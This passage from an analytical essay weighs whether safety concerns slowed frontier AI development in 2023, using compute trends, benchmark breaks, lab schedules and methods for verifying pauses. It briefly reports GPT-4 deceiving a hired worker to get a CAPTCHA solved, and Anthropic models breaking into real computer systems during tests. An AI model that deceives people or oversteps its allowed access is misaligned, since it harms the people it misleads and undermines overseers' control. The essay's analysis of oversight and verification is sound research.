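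| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic | Up to half of a three-month lead | Nobody outside, though a false prospectus carries legal risk |

All the real cases from 2023 are release delays. OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop or postpone training for safety reasons until 2026, and Fortune reports that OpenAI first paused aspects of development in response to safety concerns in August of that year. If that is right, OpenAI had no such pause in 2023, and caution does not explain why it wasn't training GPT-5 in April 2023.

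This is some of the strongest evidence against a deliberate development slowdown in 2023, but it comes from a company with an interest in presenting its 2026 pause as a landmark. It also doesn't cover safety work that takes up chips and staff, and a smaller slowdown like the one caused by OpenAI's monitoring could have gone unreported in 2023.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been too early

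Amodei didn't sign the 2023 letter, and he now argues that slowing down made little sense then. He says the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. His argument fits Bostrom's advice to save a pause for when researchers can study a dangerous system directly.

Amodei is mostly right about what the models could do. GPT-4 did nothing close to breaking into another company. In a test before its release, it did tell a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, but human testers helped it. Researchers in 2023 would have had fewer dangerous behaviours to study, and no AI agents capable of doing much of the work. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best safety researchers.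 He now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome.

The argument is weaker against the other purpose of the 2023 letter, which was to give people time to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits. That work doesn't require a dangerous model, so it is hard to argue that 2023 was too early to begin. In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees complained that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development, and they thought those tools might be needed soon. A six-month pause might not have produced them, though, and governments could have started on them without any pause.

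Amodei also has an interest in this version of events, since it makes him right both not to pause in 2023 and to slow down in 2026. But his account counts against the claim that safety concerns held back frontier training in 2023. He heads one of the most safety-minded labs and says the models of the time weren't dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, so it's unlikely that his company was secretly slowing down.

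## What evidence would tell a slowdown from continued acceleration

Epoch AI detected an earlier slowdown in frontier AI, finding that the training compute of the largest models grew more slowly after about 2018, at around 4.2-fold a year. It guessed that developers had used up spare computing capacity and then had to build dedicated clusters, but it wasn't confident in this explanation. Even with six years of hindsight, its 80% confidence interval for the date of the change ran from October 2016 to August 2019. Determining whether safety concerns slowed AI in 2023 would require a precise date and a cause for an effect that probably lasted months at most.

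It is hard to tell whether safety concerns slowed development because nobody can observe when a model would have arrived without them. Chip shortages, costs, disappointing results and caution can all delay the same model. Labs also disclose very little. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists Inflection-2 as the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget in 2023, at about 10²⁵ calculations. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

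### Training compute against its earlier trend

If compute grows fourfold a year, a six-month pause by every leading lab would leave each later model with half the compute it would otherwise have had, provided growth then resumes at the old rate. On a logarithmic chart, the line after the pause would have the same slope as before but sit lower than it would have without the pause.

To detect a step down in the trend, we need to know where the trend would otherwise have gone. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to predict the training compute of the largest model in March 2023. Growth of fourfold a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ calculations and growth of fivefold gives 3 × 10²⁵, while its estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 was therefore six months early on the first trend and three months late on the second. Both growth rates are reasonable readings of the data, but they put GPT-4's expected date nine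 months apart, which is longer than a six-month pause.

Individual models also differ from the trend because some labs have more money or chips than others. If about two-thirds of models fall between half and twice the trend, a six-month pause shifts the trend line by no more than the typical scatter of a single model. Epoch AI's fits to the largest models imply roughly this much scatter, if Epoch reports the errors in natural logarithms.

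The number of models needed on each side of the pause is about

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *δ*)²

where *σ* is the scatter and *δ* the shift, both as logarithms. The 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real pause and a 5% chance of a false alarm. This version assumes that we already know the growth rate. If we have to estimate it from the same models, the 2 at the front becomes an 8, because slightly slower growth throughout can look much like a pause in the middle.

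| Typical scatter around the trend | Models needed on each side, growth rate known | Models needed on each side, growth rate estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 6 | 22 |
| Factor of 2 | 16 | 63 |
| Factor of 3 | 40 | 158 |

Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra was the only model announced in 2023 that used more compute than GPT-4. Even if we knew the earlier trend perfectly, we would detect a six-month pause from one later model only about 17% of the time. With two later models, we could reliably detect only pauses of about a year or longer. More data won't help much with 2023, because collecting sixteen later models would take years, and something else would have changed the trend by then.

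The table is also optimistic because it treats each model's deviation as independent. Successive models share chips, methods and staff, so if one is above the trend, the next probably is too. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) tested how well researchers can detect the effect of a health policy from a single series of measurements. With 20 measurements and moderately correlated errors, the policy had to shift the level by three times the size of the random errors to be detected. Series of ten measurements gave unreliable results.

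A short time series can be enough to detect a slowdown if the effect is large. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses from pandemic school closures, argues that researchers don't always need many time points. A two-year pause would cut later compute by a factor of 16, which would be visible from a handful of models before and after it. The compute data are therefore decent evidence against a very long pause by every leading lab, but nearly useless for detecting a short one.

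Annual averages are worse evidence, because a median can jump just because the mix of models counted has changed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the median training compute of notable models grew 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold the next year. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that AI development had nearly stopped in 2025.

A pause may not even cause a permanent delay. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which labs keep adding chips. The model assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power spent on research. Computing power doubles every six months, so a lab's potential pace doubles every year. When the lab resumes, it can do the missed work faster because it has more chips than it would have had during the pause. Gan's equation implies that a lab six months behind at the end of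 a pause is 2.7 months behind a year later and 1.3 months behind after two years.

Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a later period, when AI does much of the research, so they may not fit 2023. But if labs caught up like this, a slowdown in 2023 could have delayed that year's models but left almost no trace in those of 2025.

### Capability scores

Measuring what models can do avoids some of these problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale. They also simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months. In simulations of steady progress, however, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

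In the real data, the estimated break is in April 2024, after which the frontier improved 1.95 times as fast. This is ambiguous evidence about 2023, because the end of a slowdown looks the same as the start of an acceleration. The usual explanation for the break is reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first one about five months later. The estimated date could easily be off by that much, so the gap is only a small reason to look for another cause.

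GPT-4's long lead is just as ambiguous. It topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, while the median leader since then has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This could mean that its successors were late or that GPT-4 was early. If GPT-4 was six months early, as the fourfold trend implies, its early arrival accounts for half of that year.

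Epoch AI interpolates between record-setting models in one version of its analysis so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. It also warns that the acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics, which labs targeted because computers can check the answers. Progress in other fields could have been slower.

### Calendars and budgets inside the labs

The time between the end of training and release measures release delay, so it is evidence about development only if we also know when the next training run started. For 2023, we have a rough figure for GPT-4, a range for the first Claude, and hardly any start dates for the next runs. Product work or a shortage of chips to serve customers can lengthen the delay.

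The gap between a lab's internal and public models can distinguish delayed releases from slower development. If public models stop improving while internal ones keep getting better, the lab is delaying releases. If both stop improving, development has slowed. Nobody outside the labs has a systematic record of this gap for 2023.

Labs can also have commercial reasons for withholding a model. In 2024 Anthropic didn't release Claude 3.5 Opus as planned. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training the model and was using it to improve a smaller one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for the newer, mid-sized Sonnet. If Sonnet could do most of what the new Opus could, Anthropic had little reason to sell the larger model. An outsider who knew only that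 Anthropic had withheld a powerful model might have mistaken this for caution.

Planned dates are hard to interpret, as the same model shows. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Amodei went from promising the model that year to expecting it "at some point", without mentioning a safety problem. Large technical projects often run late. Safety work can also slow a lab that finishes on time, if the schedule already included six months for that work. We would need to see how much of the schedule the lab set aside for safety, and the leading labs published no such schedules in 2023.

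If safety work is displacing development, its share of staff and computing should rise. But a lab that doubles its chips and gives a tenth of them to safety is still training with far more chips than before. Moving developers to safety work should slow development more than hiring the same number of new safety researchers would. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the dozens of technical staff whom Anthropic had already moved to safety and security in 2026 came mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models).

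The best 2023 figure for computing power devoted to safety is OpenAI's July promise to give a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never got that much. Even if it had, the effect might have been modest. In Gan's model, taking 10% of the computing power away from research slows progress by only about 5%, because each additional chip contributes less. On that assumption, a 12-month project would take about 12.6 months, compared with 13.3 if progress slowed in proportion to the computing power lost.

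### Comparing labs and countries

If safety policies slow development, labs and countries with stricter policies should fall behind similar ones without them, but close matches are hard to find. Meta's leaders didn't sign the extinction statement, and Meta improved its models quickly in 2023. However, it was starting from behind and could copy methods that already worked, while OpenAI had to discover what came after GPT-4.

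China's approval rules for chatbots had no American equivalent. But the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If Chinese models fell further behind in 2023, the chip restrictions are at least as good an explanation as the approval rules, especially because those rules exempted research.

Labs also affect one another. If OpenAI slowed down and Google slowed in response, a comparison between them would show no effect. If Google sped up to take advantage, the comparison would exaggerate how much the frontier had slowed.

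### Attributing a delay to safety

Once we know that a training run started late, we can ask what it was waiting for. A run can begin only when the chips, data, money and safety measures are all ready, so the last of them sets the date:

*T* = the latest of the chip, data, money and safety dates

*T*₀ = the latest of the chip, data and money dates

Suppose the data and money for a training run are ready in May, the chips arrive in June, and the safety team finishes in August. Safety work delayed the run by two months. If the chips had arrived in September instead, the same safety work would have caused no delay. So proof that a lab did a lot of safety work, or even that managers refused to start without it, doesn't establish a delay unless we also know when the chips arrived.

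Documents from the time are the best evidence of why a lab waited, because explanations can change over the years, as Anthropic's did for its delay of the first Claude. An email from March 2023 postponing a training run until certain tests were complete, for example, would be stronger evidence than later interviews.

Decisions that cost money are also good evidence, since a lab has no reason to pay for a fake delay unless the publicity is worth more. If a lab rented 25,000 chips at $2 an hour each and left them idle for six months, it would spend about $220 million, which should appear in its accounts. In practice, the lab would use the chips for something else. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposed that labs pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and passed on advice that they plan other uses for the idle computing power. Such plans make a pause cheaper,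 and so more likely to happen, but harder to verify. The paper also passed on advice not to promise release dates, which would leave outsiders with fewer missed deadlines to examine.

Comparing a lab with a similar rival can separate the effect of safety policy from shared causes such as a chip shortage. Imagine two labs that buy the same chips, have similar funding and normally take 18 months between models. During a shortage, one adopts a strict safety policy and takes 26 months to produce its next model, while the other takes 22. The shortage probably explains four months of the first lab's delay, which leaves four for the policy. But with only two labs, a single failed training run could explain the whole difference between them. Documents and costs would also have to support the safety explanation before anyone should be confident in it.

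### Checking a pause from outside

Tech Trenches says its objection about the original November date for Anthropic's next training run also applies to the new date, because nobody outside the company will see the run start. The objection is mostly right about what outsiders can check now, but some of the available kinds of evidence can answer it much better than others.

A company statement is the weakest evidence. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company will slow or stop development when necessary, "as we have done before", but he gives no dates for outsiders to check. Anthropic's statement is better because it names two months. If a model appears too soon to have started pretraining in January, people will know that something in the statement was wrong. Lehane acknowledges that frontier labs largely set their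 own rules, and he calls for independent verification.

A company can be penalized for lying in a securities filing. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its filing on 26 October, before the planned November start, so it can't have missed the date first and thought of a safety explanation afterwards. It could still have known by then that it would be late for some other reason. The filing, as Tech Trenches quotes it, also gives no original date.

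Companies going public routinely list a wide range of risks, a finance professor told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning in such a filing that safety measures could slow progress is therefore weak evidence that they did. A statement that the company has already delayed a training run is much stronger evidence, because it makes a factual claim about the past that could be false.

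Filings can also reveal restraint that a company hasn't advertised. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gotten into real computer systems during tests, and that it then paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic probably didn't invent the pause to impress investors.

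Embedded evaluators could answer most of the objection. An evaluator with access to internal schedules could confirm that the run was scheduled for November, that the chips were ready and that safety work was the reason for moving it. METR was studying Anthropic's data until 29 October, so outsiders can be present while such a plan is still current. An evaluator could also check records of which jobs used a new model during Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

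The value of this evidence depends on what the lab lets evaluators see and publish. Mowshowitz writes that labs haven't given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. One of the numbers we would most like to have is how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to an explainer by Globaia, the company planned a check of this but dropped it before METR had reached any conclusions.

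Evaluators sometimes publicly disagree with the companies they review. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. But for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR relied on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared, and acknowledged that its methods would not have held up if the company had tried to game the review.

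Monitoring the chips themselves would depend least on trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could count chips, use high-level measurements to classify what they are doing, and re-run part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Suppose a lab disguises a forbidden training run as permitted work, and the run makes up 5% of its records. If inspectors re-run 60 records at random and can recognise every false one, they have about a 95% chance of catching it:

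1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres with satellite images and suppliers' records. Both methods would work better on one large site than on many small ones, and labs are getting better at spreading training across several sites. Whistleblowers could still expose a training run spread out like this. Satellite images are also poor evidence of a pause at a known site, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI now uses satellite images to track large data centres and estimates how many chips each leading lab uses, but these data can't show what any particular chip was doing.

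Countries that have agreed to pause can't wait years for evidence, as historians can. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a rival that had stopped. Two years into a pause, it would need less than six months, because both sides have kept adding chips. Inspectors would therefore have to catch cheating sooner as the pause went on, which costs more. On Gan's assumptions, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months.

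In 2023 no outsider had this kind of access to a leading lab's training schedule. That September, Alaga and Schuett noted that their scheme would have no monitoring by default and would rely on developers' goodwill. New evidence about that year must therefore come mainly from old records, perhaps through lawsuits like the one that made OpenAI's early emails public.

### Findings that should change people's minds

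These findings would make a development slowdown in 2023 much more likely:

- Internal messages from 2023 show that a leading lab had the chips, data and money for a larger run and postponed it for safety reasons.
- Computing records show that safety work took around a third of the resources that two or more leading labs would otherwise have used for training.
- A lab's accounts show that it abandoned an expensive run over safety, and no rival trained a similar model for several months.

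These would make it much less likely:

- Delivery and computing records show that the leading labs started their largest runs as soon as the hardware was ready.
- Project schedules show that safety teams regularly finished before the chips arrived.
- Board papers show that a lab brought a run forward because it feared what a less careful rival would do with the lead.
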